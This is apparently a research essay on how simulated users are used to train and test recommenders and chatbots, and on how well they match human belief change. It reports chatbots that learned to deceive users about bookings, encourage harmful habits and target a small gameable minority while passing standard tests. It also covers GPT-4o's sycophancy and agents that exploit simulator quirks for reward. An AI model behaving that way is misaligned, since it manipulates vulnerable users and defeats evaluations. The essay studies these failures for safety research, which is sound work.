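Simulated users might no longer move to one spot if their belief shifts were limited. The stronger peak is 140° from where a typical user starts, and each run in the training data had ten choices. With a limit of 10° per choice, a typical user could move at most 100° in a run, short of the peak. The policy might then push users less far or not at all, and only a new simulation could show which. The method of measuring and penalizing shifts doesn't need such large changes and would work either way.

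### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested chatbots instead of recommenders. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

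They did this in four settings, and harmful behavior emerged in all of them within a few rounds of training.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | What has to change in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Very little, since the user already wants to continue |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme | Very little, since the user already holds the views |
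| Booking assistance | Claim that a failed booking succeeded, or talk the user out of booking | The user believes an ordinary false statement or drops a plan |
| Action advice | Leave out the risks of something harmful that the user is considering | An undecided user decides to do it |

In one therapy conversation, an invented pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on how to hide it.

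For the best-known result, the researchers divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward harmful encouragement, and others who don't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give the others appropriate advice.

As with the simulated moderates described at the beginning, a policy that can identify the gameable users gains by pushing only them. When they are 2% of users, this raises the average rating only slightly, but the training method could magnify the gain. If all the conversations were pooled and the gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could make up almost a third of the top-rated sixteenth.

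In the main experiment, the chatbot got a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Because these descriptions might make gameable users too easy to identify, the researchers also tried other cues with populations that were half gameable. When the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster. When it started with identical information about every user, it had to identify the gameable ones during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

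Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the chatbot that targeted 2% of users. Filtering the training data had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead.

### What the chatbot experiments leave open

These results don't show that a chatbot can radicalize anyone. In the therapy setting, where the 2% result comes from, users arrive wanting the harmful thing and reward the chatbot for approving of it. Their beliefs need not change, so the result would hold even under a strict limit on belief shifts. A filter that removed users for giving unusual feedback would eliminate the result, but that is a separate kind of rule. The political setting doesn't require a belief shift either.

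The booking result would also hold under any sensible limit on belief change, but a crude limit could hide it. A customer who is told that a flight is booked goes from unsure to nearly certain in one sentence, and most real customers would do the same. If a rule blocked every large, fast change in belief, the simulated customer could not be deceived, and the test would not detect the lie.

A limit on persuasion is most likely to matter in the action-advice setting, because the chatbot has to persuade an undecided user. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because a simulated user who takes the harmful step has a good experience and then tends to rate the chatbot more highly. A limit on persuasion would not change that assumption.

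The researchers didn't test real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that the findings matter as long as a small share of real people would give such feedback. That requirement is modest and has some support. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgment.

The chatbot also trained on very short conversations, in which it replied once or twice, so it could not learn a strategy that changes someone over weeks. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. They suspect better training methods would change this.

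Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, learned the same behaviors, though all of these models are small by 2026 standards. A newer study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), suggests that targeting depends on what the chatbot can find out about its users. The study trained chatbots to satisfy a mix of users, some of whom were in the wrong in the situation they described. When users' traits were visible, the chatbot learned to target, much as in the earlier experiments. When users' goals were hidden, as they usually are when chatbots are trained to be empathetic, it became more likely to take everyone's side, including that of users who had explicitly asked for the opposite.

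The chatbot could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't, but it acted as if it had lowered its standard for approving of their conduct. The study measures what the chatbot endorses, which can change without any change in users' beliefs, so a limit on belief shifts should make little difference to the results.

### Newer simulated users

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of work suggesting that training language models on simulated users is promising. Recent simulators also rely less on hand-written rules like those in the recommender tests above. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), language models play the users. Each simulated user keeps a memory of its choices and periodically reflects on it, which can change its stated preferences.

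Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PsyBer-Agent* that most simulated users respond realistically in the short term but don't capture fatigue, mood or shifting preferences. They built simulated users with three internal states that change over time, and calibrated these users against real interaction logs. However, click logs don't record beliefs, so they can be used to check whether a simulated user clicks like a person, but not whether it changes its mind like one.

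Even clicks are hard to predict. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on simulated engagement. It attributes 48% of its simulator's errors to choices that are partly random or depend on circumstances the simulator can't observe, and concludes that the simulator is useful as a stand-in for reward but "not an oracle". These three papers present tools rather than evidence of manipulation. If a policy trained on one of them did learn to manipulate, designers would have to check how far the users' preferences had moved before they could say whether a limit on that movement would remove the effect.

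### Training on feedback from real people

Companies have also trained chatbots on real reactions, which avoids the problem of simulated users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to get a "Love Reaction" from users. Because messages like "bye, sending love!" had often received one, the chatbot began to say goodbye too much. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with more aggressive training. The chatbot exploited a signal from real users, but this was harmless and didn't change what anyone believed.

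A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good ratings in trials with real users persuaded the company to release the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

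The OpenAI episode is the closest real counterpart to the experiments with simulated thumbs-up, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode most resembles the political setting, in which the chatbot gets better ratings by agreeing with what the user already thinks. A test that strictly limited how far simulated users could change their minds could still have caught the problem. Neither the experiments nor OpenAI's account includes a measurement of what months of such agreement would do to a person's beliefs.

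## How closely simulated users match human belief change

A language model playing the user reads what the policy has said and reacts based on what it learned about people in training, so researchers don't have to specify how the user's preferences change. The simulated therapy users in Williams and colleagues' experiments worked this way. In 2026, several teams tested whether real people react similarly by giving people and models the same material and comparing the results.

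### Three Reddit comments

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight loss drugs such as Ozempic. Each person rated a statement on each subject from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments about it, and rated it again. Six language models then simulated every participant. Each model received the person's first rating, demographic details, personality scores and the same comments, and had to produce the second rating.

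Five of the six models showed no clear average bias in either direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The typical prediction for an individual was off by 0.64 to 0.90 points, depending on the model, on a scale four points wide.

The models also changed their ratings too often and by too little. Simulated participants often moved by a single point, while people were much more likely to keep their first rating and tended to move further when they did change it. Most of the models overused the neutral answer and underused the two ends of the scale.

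The models also ranked the three comments by how convincing the participant would find them, and their rankings were unrelated to the participants' own. This matters for training because a policy learns which arguments work from the reactions it gets.

The models' accuracy depended almost entirely on being given the person's first rating. When they had to guess it from the person's age, job and personality, all six failed to reproduce either the first ratings or the second ones. Leaving out the personal details made no consistent difference. In longer simulations, each new opinion becomes the starting point for the next round. Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up until the simulated opinions no longer resemble anyone's, a risk they call "simulation drift", but they tested only one round.

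### More easily influenced, but by smaller steps

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* that models are more easily influenced than people, which seems to conflict with the finding that models don't change their views enough. The study used records of 341 people who rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel on a five-point scale, saw how several others had rated the same statements, and could then revise their answers. Twelve models went through the same steps.

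The main measure is the correlation between how far a person's rating was from the average of the others' ratings and how far the person then moved. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching up to 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. For the remaining model, Qwen3-4B, the correlation was about zero, so how far its simulated users moved was almost unrelated to how far they were from the group.

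A correlation like this measures how reliably users move toward the group, not how far. It would have been the same if every simulated user had moved half as far. The models' average change was also larger than people's, but the models chose their own first ratings. "Strongly disagree" was the most common first rating among models that reason before answering. Those models probably started further from the group than the real participants did, so they had more room to move toward it.

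The two studies are compatible because how often users move and how far they move are separate errors. The tasks also differ, since Pohl and colleagues' participants read arguments for and against, while Proma and colleagues' participants saw what other people believed. An invented example with 100 people and 100 simulated users shows how a simulator can make both errors at once:

| | People | Simulated users |
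|---|---|---|
| Keep their rating | 80 | 55 |
| Move one point | 0 | 45 |
| Move two points | 20 | 0 |
| Average movement | 0.40 points | 0.45 points |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 points | 0.50 points |

The simulated users change their minds more than twice as often as people do, and they move slightly further on average, but none of them moves as far as the 20 people who changed their minds.

The difference grows over several rounds. Suppose the same 20 people are persuadable every time, while each simulated user has a fresh 45% chance of moving in each round. After five rounds, 80 people still haven't moved, but about 95 of the 100 simulated users have moved at least once. A policy trained on these simulated users would learn to nudge everybody a little rather than to find the 20 people who can be moved a long way.

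### Which arguments change a mind

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. They then had eight models play the person who wrote the post and decide whether each reply had changed that person's view.

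The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases in which the model and the person agree, and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Since exactly half of the replies had succeeded, *pₑ* is 0.5 whatever share of a model's answers are yes. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, which means that the worst model matched the real outcome about 54% of the time and the best, GPT-5.5, about 59%, compared with 50% by chance.

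Part of the disagreement may come from the labels. Someone who conceded a minor point gets the same label as someone who changed sides, and a human reader might also have trouble guessing which reply would succeed. But noisy labels can't explain why the models erred in opposite directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had worked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that hadn't.

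The instructions mattered as much as the model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted the writer's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the writer, it accepted only about 17% of the failed replies but also rejected about 76% of the successful ones. A developer could turn gullible simulated users into stubborn ones by rewording the prompt, perhaps without noticing.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated replies in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, where the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Of the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. An OpenAI model playing the same users pushed back 27.1% of the time in each case.

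The model reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that another model had judged incorrect, the simulated users disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong, even though it was supposed to be playing the person who made it.

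A model that behaves like this would be a poor stand-in for Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks developing a false mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. It would probably have pointed out the mistake on the first day, and the chatbot would have looked harmless in a test that used it. Not every model has this fault. In a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement about as strongly as real users did, but they pushed back far more often overall.

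### Linking beliefs in a network

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a simulated user that changes its mind more like a human does. The researchers first collected data on how people change their minds. Participants in the US rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, and participants gave a new rating after each of its messages.

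The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups according to how the ratings changed. The 44 people in one group barely changed their ratings. The 40 in the other moved a long way toward GPT-5's position early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer to it on average. These results show that large shifts within minutes are common in conversations about subjects like whether social media are making people stupid. They don't prove that there are two kinds of people, because the sorting method will split any set of records into however many groups the researchers specify.

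The simulator stores a person's beliefs in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked statements that each have a probability. Suppose a simulated person thinks there is a 70% chance that social media are making people stupid if short videos reduce attention spans, and a 20% chance if they don't. (The figures are invented.) If the person is undecided about attention spans, the probability of the main claim is

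0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

A message that raises the belief about attention spans to 70% brings the main belief to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, or 55%. The main belief moves only half as far as the supporting one. In this example, even the best evidence about attention spans can't raise the main belief above 70% through this link.

In the real simulator, a language model splits each message into separate claims and identifies which beliefs they relate to. The program then shifts those beliefs slightly. The size of the shift depends on how relevant the claim is and whether it suits the simulated person, who may respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority. Another step turns the updated beliefs into a reply.

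To test whether simulated users changed their minds too easily, Moore and colleagues wrote a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or that it was false. Ordinary language-model users moved about 8 points more for this persuader than for GPT-5, while the network-based users moved about 7 points less. One ordinary simulated user's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92% after repetition alone but stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments. All the human participants talked with GPT-5, so there is no human figure for comparison, but it seems unlikely that many people would react like that.

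The direction of the argument could matter just as much. One language-model user had the network described in its prompt but did not update its beliefs by the network's rules. Its belief that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued for the claim. When the belief started at 99% and GPT-5 argued against the claim, it stayed at 99%.

The network-based users also looked more human. A language model scored conversations for human likeness, giving them 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for ordinary simulated users. These scores come from a single model, however, and the two kinds of simulated user performed almost equally in a more direct test, which compared their belief changes with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network-based users, 0.145 for the ordinary ones, and 0.151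 when the researchers used another real person's belief change as the prediction.

Simulated users scored better than real people because the test measures average error. This doesn't mean they are more humanlike. If people's belief shifts follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, a simulator that always predicts the average shift will miss a person's actual shift by 0.80σ on average, while the shifts of two randomly chosen people will differ by 1.13σ on average. The measure therefore favors simulated users that are all alike. Moore and colleagues treat this test as a pilot because the differences are so small.

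### Policies that exploit the simulated user

Errors like these do more damage when a policy trains on the simulated users, because the policy can learn to depend on the errors. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for customer-service tasks, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They ran the training at two settings of the customer's "temperature", which controls how random a model's word choices are. The customer was highly predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0.

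The agent trained on the predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward. The researchers then tested both agents with customers played by a different model, GPT-4.1. In the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained on the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with DeepSeek customers. The agent trained on the varied customer had earned less reward in training, but its score held up with GPT-4.1 customers and eventually overtook the other agent's.

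The agent had apparently learned how to get hints or favorable replies from one customer. The researchers infer this simulator exploit from the scores, not from particular phrases. Nobody's beliefs change in these tasks, so the experiment shows only that a policy can learn to exploit a language-model user, not that it would do so by changing the user's opinions.

*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a small model both played a user with hidden information and judged the agent's answers. Agents learned to write long answers repeatedly until the small model became confused and either revealed the information or gave them unearned credit.

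Switching to a different model for the final test, as both teams did, catches exploits that work on only one simulator but misses those that work on every language model and not on people. Chen, Chen and Li found that the models' responses matched one another considerably more closely than any model's matched people's. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on simulated users for tasks that include persuasion, then tests them on a panel of nine simulated users. It warns that even simulators from different model families may share biases, and nobody has tested its agents on people.

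### The same persona, a different person

A developer who wants to know which of two policies is more manipulative might test both on identical simulated users and compare the results. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the users don't stay identical, so the test isn't the randomized experiment with perfectly matched groups that it appears to be.

One example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other speaks in generalities. The prompt doesn't mention how fit the man is, so the model infers it from the conversation. He becomes a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone who rarely exercises with the other.

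In a real experiment, the average outcome under treatment *a* is

Σ *E*[*Y* | *a*, *x*] *P*(*x*),

where *Y* is the outcome, *x* is a type of person, and *P*(*x*) is the share of that type in the sample. Random assignment makes *P*(*x*) the same for both treatments. In the simulation, it becomes *P*(*x* | *a*), which depends on the treatment.

Suppose that 80% of athletes and 40% of other people are satisfied, whichever coach they get. If the technical coach's client turns into an athlete three times out of four, and the other coach's client only one time in four, then 70% of the technical coach's clients will be satisfied, compared with 50% of the other coach's. The technical coach will appear 20 points better even though the coaches are equally good.

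To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. They calculate the share of users giving each answer under each treatment, add up the absolute differences between the two treatments, and divide by two. If 60% of users are citizens under one treatment and 45% under the other, the result is 0.15. Chance alone will usually produce some difference. With 30 trials per treatment, a yes-or-no question that splits evenly would give about 0.10 even without any drift.

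The researchers tested six models on opinion surveys and on conversations about books and films, and found substantial drift in most combinations. To reduce it, they asked the simulated users for more details about themselves, wrote the same details into the persona for both treatments, and started again. This often worked. Answers to questions closely related to the topic usually helped, but adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the drift worse.

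This kind of drift would be particularly confusing in a test for radicalization. If a simulated moderate watches extremist videos and then expresses extremist views, the model may be representing a moderate whose mind has changed, or it may have filled in the background of someone who watches such videos because they already agree with them. The transcript could look the same either way. Panel studies of real viewers have the same ambiguity, and a model trained on what people write online has probably learned the association without learning what causes it. Asking simulated users about their politics wouldn't show which had happened, since the videos are supposed to change their politics. Asking about their birthplace or earlier life would be a better check.

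### The rarest reactions

The users who matter most in a test for manipulation may be one in a thousand or fewer, and none of these studies measures how they react. Pohl and colleagues come closest, because they compared the spread of people's shifts as well as the average. But even if none of their 391 participants had reacted extremely, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as about one in 130, by the rule of three. They also chose topics that were not too closely tied to people's identities, so that opinions could change.

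The other comparisons with people are even less informative about extreme belief change. Moore and colleagues recorded some very large shifts, but they tested accuracy directly with only 76 people and one statement. Chen, Chen and Li's yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete change of mind. The experiments on exploitation and persona drift did not measure human reactions.

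Matching human averages is almost no evidence that simulated users also match the extremes. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that several models predicted which combinations of brand and promotion shoppers would prefer, with correlations above 0.85, but lost most of the variation among shoppers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), simulated survey answers varied less than human ones, and every simulated participant gave the same answer on 28 survey outcomes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found that the simulators missed some common human behaviors and produced others that real users did not.

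Training a model specifically to imitate users can help. The small model in *OdysSim* (2026) nearly matched real customers' reactions to a service agent, and came closer than any other simulator in the comparison, including much larger models. But these were ordinary reactions to retail and airline problems.

Matching both the average and the standard deviation of human shifts would still not be enough. In the earlier example, where 4% of people move 50 points and nobody else moves, the average shift is 2 points and the standard deviation is about 10. If shifts with the same average and standard deviation followed a normal curve, fewer than one person in a million would move 50 points or more. A developer who checked only those two figures could not tell which of these populations the simulator should resemble.

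Simulated users sometimes change their minds completely, like the one that went from 3% to 92%. If one in 100 reacts this way, that rate may happen to match the share of people who are highly susceptible. But the simulated users would be responding to a repeated sentence, while people would be responding to something else, so a policy trained on the simulated users would learn to repeat itself.

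## Should tests allow large simulated belief shifts?

The case for letting simulated users change their minds far and fast has three steps:

1. Some real people come to hold extreme or false beliefs quickly.
2. A test for manipulation should include whatever reactions real people have.
3. So the test must allow large, fast belief shifts.

People can change their beliefs quickly, but the cases vary widely. Allan Brooks developed his delusion in three weeks, and Caleb Cain's beliefs shifted over about two years. In persuasion experiments, some participants moved more than 40 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. None of these people went from moderate politics to extremism in one sitting.

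The second premise is reasonable if it means that designers shouldn't exclude a reaction just because it is rare. But it doesn't specify how often the reaction should occur, and it may be too narrow, because a reaction can be possible even if nobody has documented it. People have had long conversations with chatbots for only a few years, and a new policy may be more persuasive than anything in the records.

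The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A simulated user is a rule for how a person reacts at each step, while a case record mostly gives a beginning, an end and some of what happened in between. Brooks's case supports a rule under which someone could become deluded over 300 hours of conversation, but not one under which a single message has the same effect. If reading the message takes a minute, a user who follows the second rule changes 18,000 times as fast as Brooks did. The policy would learn to hold someone's attention for weeks under the first rule and to send the message under the second.

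Cain and Brooks chose to keep coming back, when most people would have stopped. A simulated user who watches whatever comes next, or who can't leave, won't drop out where most real users would. Cain also knew 4chan before he found the videos. If the recommender is the only influence in the simulation, and a simulated Cain changes as much as the real one did, the recommender will look responsible for the whole change.

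Someone may resist an idea for months and then accept it after a single conversation. A strict limit on how far each message can move a belief would rule out that change. It would be better to let a simulated user make such a jump only if it has a similar history. Some large, fast shifts are also ordinary, such as believing a booking confirmation.

### Exploitation and expected harm

Designers may want to know whether a policy would exploit highly susceptible users if they existed, and how much harm to expect once the policy is in use. A simulation can help test for exploitation because designers can include such users in it. Expected harm depends on how many such people there are, how often the policy would target them, and what would then happen to them.

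Williams and colleagues say they want to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to establish how often it happens in the real world. They found that a chatbot learned to target and exploit a 2% minority of users, and they saw little sign of the effect weakening at smaller shares.

The rarity of susceptible users mainly affects the expected harm. If there are a tenth as many of them and the policy treats each one the same way, it does a tenth of the harm. A policy that identifies these users perfectly still gains reward by manipulating each one, however few there are. But if it sometimes manipulates the wrong people, it loses reward on them, so rarity also affects the incentive to manipulate.

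Suppose a cue, such as a pattern of past clicks, flags 80% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the results for a million users.

| | 2% susceptible | 0.1% susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users flagged | 16,000 | 800 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged user is susceptible | 62% | 7% |
| Gain needed per susceptible user, as a multiple of the loss per other user | 0.6 | 12.5 |

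The last row comes from comparing the total gain with the total loss. If *s* is the susceptible share, *c* the share of them that the cue catches, and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, manipulating everyone flagged pays only if

gain / loss > *f*(1 − *s*) / (*cs*).

In the earlier invented example, a policy that pushed extremist videos gained 29 clicks on each moderate who converted after three videos and lost 20 on each moderate who never did, a ratio of 1.45. With this cue, the policy would therefore gain clicks on average if 2% of users were susceptible, but not if 0.1% were. The break-even point is about one susceptible user in 117.

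Rarity can therefore remove the incentive, but a more accurate cue restores it. If the cue wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other users, the ratio needed at 0.1% would fall from 12.5 to about 0.12. A policy can also limit its losses by stopping early. If it returned to mainstream videos after 30 unsuccessful recommendations, it would lose only six clicks on a user who didn't convert, and the break-even point would drop to about one user in 390.

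The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that Williams and colleagues tested, which had to identify gameable users during the conversation. Half of its users were gameable, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of them and 20% of the others. If those rates stayed the same with only 2% of users gameable, only about 7% of the people it targeted would be gameable. To break even, it would have to gain about 13 times as much reward from each of them as it lost on each of the others it targeted. The researchers expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users, and a chatbot trained on fewer of them would probably become more selective. Still, the result for the 2% minority probably depends heavily on the user profiles, which gave the chatbot a strong cue from the start.

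A designer who wants to dismiss an exploit because few people are susceptible should also show that the policy can't identify those people. That may be hard to show on a platform with years of viewing history for each user.

### The case for allowing any documented shift

Nobody knows how common large belief shifts are, but designers don't need to know if they allow any shift that has happened to a real person. They also avoid removing the people most at risk just because those people look like errors. Williams and colleagues defend their simulated feedback this way. Carroll and colleagues add that the degree of manipulative influence in real recommender systems "has yet to be measured", so designers can't cite evidence that it is small.

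The weakness of this position is that the records show the shift but usually not the reaction that the simulation needs. Designers have to fill in that reaction themselves, and they may exaggerate it. A language model told to play a gullible person may also be more gullible than any real person. *MIMESIS* cites earlier work on simulated users which found that hand-written instructions about user behavior produced exaggerated behavior that varied with the underlying model.

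Simulated reactions that no real person would have can also hide a real danger. If a simulated user gives in whenever the policy repeats a sentence, the policy can get most of the available reward that way and would gain little from learning a slower strategy that would work on people. So even designers who don't mind false alarms have a reason to remove such reactions.

### The case for filtering to typical reactions

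Small errors in a simulated user can add up over a long conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far the total reward in simulation can differ from the total with real users:

|*J*ʳᵉᵃˡ − *J*ˢⁱᵐ| ≤ *R* × Σ (*H* − *i*)*δᵢ*.

Here *H* is the number of turns, *R* is the largest reward for one turn, and *δᵢ* measures how much the simulated user's reactions differ from a real user's at turn *i*, counting from zero. An error in the first turn counts *H* times because it can affect every later turn.

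If 1% of the simulated user's reactions are wrong at each turn, *δ* is 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 1.1 points for a conversation of ten turns, in which the policy can earn at most 10. For 100 turns the limit is 101 points, more than the 100 the policy could earn, so it no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, but tests for slow radicalization need runs this long.

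The researchers also trained an agent to help users edit documents. Training with an ordinary language model as the user, which tended to accept bad edits, lowered the agent's score from 32.2 to 26.1. Training instead with a simulated user fitted to recorded conversations raised it to 34.6. However, a larger language model played the users in those recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that the fitted simulated user behaved more like a person.

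In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 participants compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a language model that was only told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a model fine-tuned on real people's messages won 58.1%.

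This is good evidence that fitting simulated users to human data makes a better assistant for most people, but much weaker evidence that the assistant is safe for unusual people. If the better copy had lost every comparison with 2% of the participants, its win rate would have fallen from 58.1% to about 56.9%, a drop well within the margin of error of almost four points. A developer who judged simulated users only by such win rates could remove all the susceptible ones without noticing a difference.

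### The case for keeping rare users at realistic rates

The cue calculation and any estimate of harm both depend on how many users are susceptible, so a simulation would be most informative if it had the right proportion of susceptible users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) calls a related goal "population-level fidelity", meaning that simulated sessions reproduce the patterns found across real users' sessions.

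Simulators tend to drift toward the most common behavior, so developers have to work to preserve rarer behavior. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) simulated customers of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, and found that a standard method mostly generated the most common types. They added one term to the training objective to reward variety and another to keep each type's share close to its share in the records. In a sample of a million simulated customers, the proportions by purchasing power and by type of search were similar to the real ones.

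*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) scores a set of simulated users on whether they look human and how well they cover the range of real users. For coverage, it measures the distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated user to the nearest real one. This is a good way to stop every simulated user from behaving like the average person, but the score barely changes if one real user in a thousand has no close match. If 999 real users are at a distance of 1 from the nearest simulated user and the last is at a distance of 10, the average for real users is only 1.009. The distances are based on 19 features of how people communicate, such as message length and how often they push back, and none of these measures belief change.

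The bigger obstacle is that nobody has records of users' susceptibility comparable to Taobao's records of what its customers buy. Two reasonable curves fitted to the same jihadist cases gave estimates of the number who acted within three months that differed by a factor of 14. Susceptibility also depends on the system's policy, so the rate under an older recommender may be too low for a more persuasive chatbot.

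Even at the correct rate, a simulation can include too few susceptible users. If 0.1% of users are susceptible, a simulation with 1,000 users has a 37% chance of including none. Designers can make 10% of the simulated users susceptible instead and correct for it in training by multiplying each susceptible user's reward by 0.01 and everyone else's by 1.11. Training then includes enough susceptible users for the policy to learn from, but the policy's incentive is the same as at 0.1%.

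Estimates of harm should use realistic rates of belief change. A range of rates makes more sense for testing whether a policy would exploit anyone, because the true rate is unknown and the policy's incentive to exploit users may depend on it. The argument for filtering is right that both uses need evidence that people react the way the simulated users do.

### Filters that developers already use

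Most existing filters keep a policy from exploiting errors in a simulation, though they differ in what they restrict. They were not designed to assess whether a belief shift is plausible.

**Staying close to past behavior.** Shi and colleagues found that a policy trained on their simulated customers could do well in the simulation but badly in the real shop. The simulation was more accurate when the policy behaved as the search engine had in the past. Each of the engine's actions was a list of numbers, and most past actions were small, so the researchers reduced the reward for large ones:

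*r*′ = *r* / (1 + *ρ* max(‖*a*‖ − *μ*, 0)).

Here ‖*a*‖ is the size of the action, *μ* is the size above which the penalty begins, and *ρ* sets how strict the penalty is. With *μ* set to 0.01 and *ρ* to 1, an action of size 0.51 had its reward divided by 1.5. In live comparisons, the policy trained with the penalty always produced more sales than the one trained without it.

An important advantage of this penalty is that it restricts the policy, not the simulated customers. A policy that has learned to avoid large actions will probably keep avoiding them in the real shop, whereas a cap on simulated people's reactions won't limit how real people react. But the penalty is safe only if the past behavior was safe, and a test that uses it can't show what a less restricted policy would do. Taobao's simulated customers also had no beliefs to change, since they could only buy something, turn the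 page or leave.

**Penalizing uncertain predictions.** Another approach, introduced in *MOPO* (2020), lowers the reward wherever the simulation is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form as

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the predicted reward for action *a* in situation *s*, *u* is the uncertainty, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often estimate *u* by training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. The aim is to capture what the models don't know because they have little data, as opposed to real randomness in how people behave.

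Suppose five models predict that a moderate will click on 1, 1, 2, 8 and 8 of ten extremist videos. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so with *λ* = 1 the penalized reward is 0.7. If all five models predict 3 clicks on ten mainstream videos, there is no penalty and the reward stays at 3, so the policy will choose the mainstream videos.

This is a good outcome for a company that wants a cautious policy. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the guarantee behind it in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*. If the penalty is at least as large as the simulation's error, the trained policy will do nearly as well in reality as the best policy that stays where the simulation is reliable.

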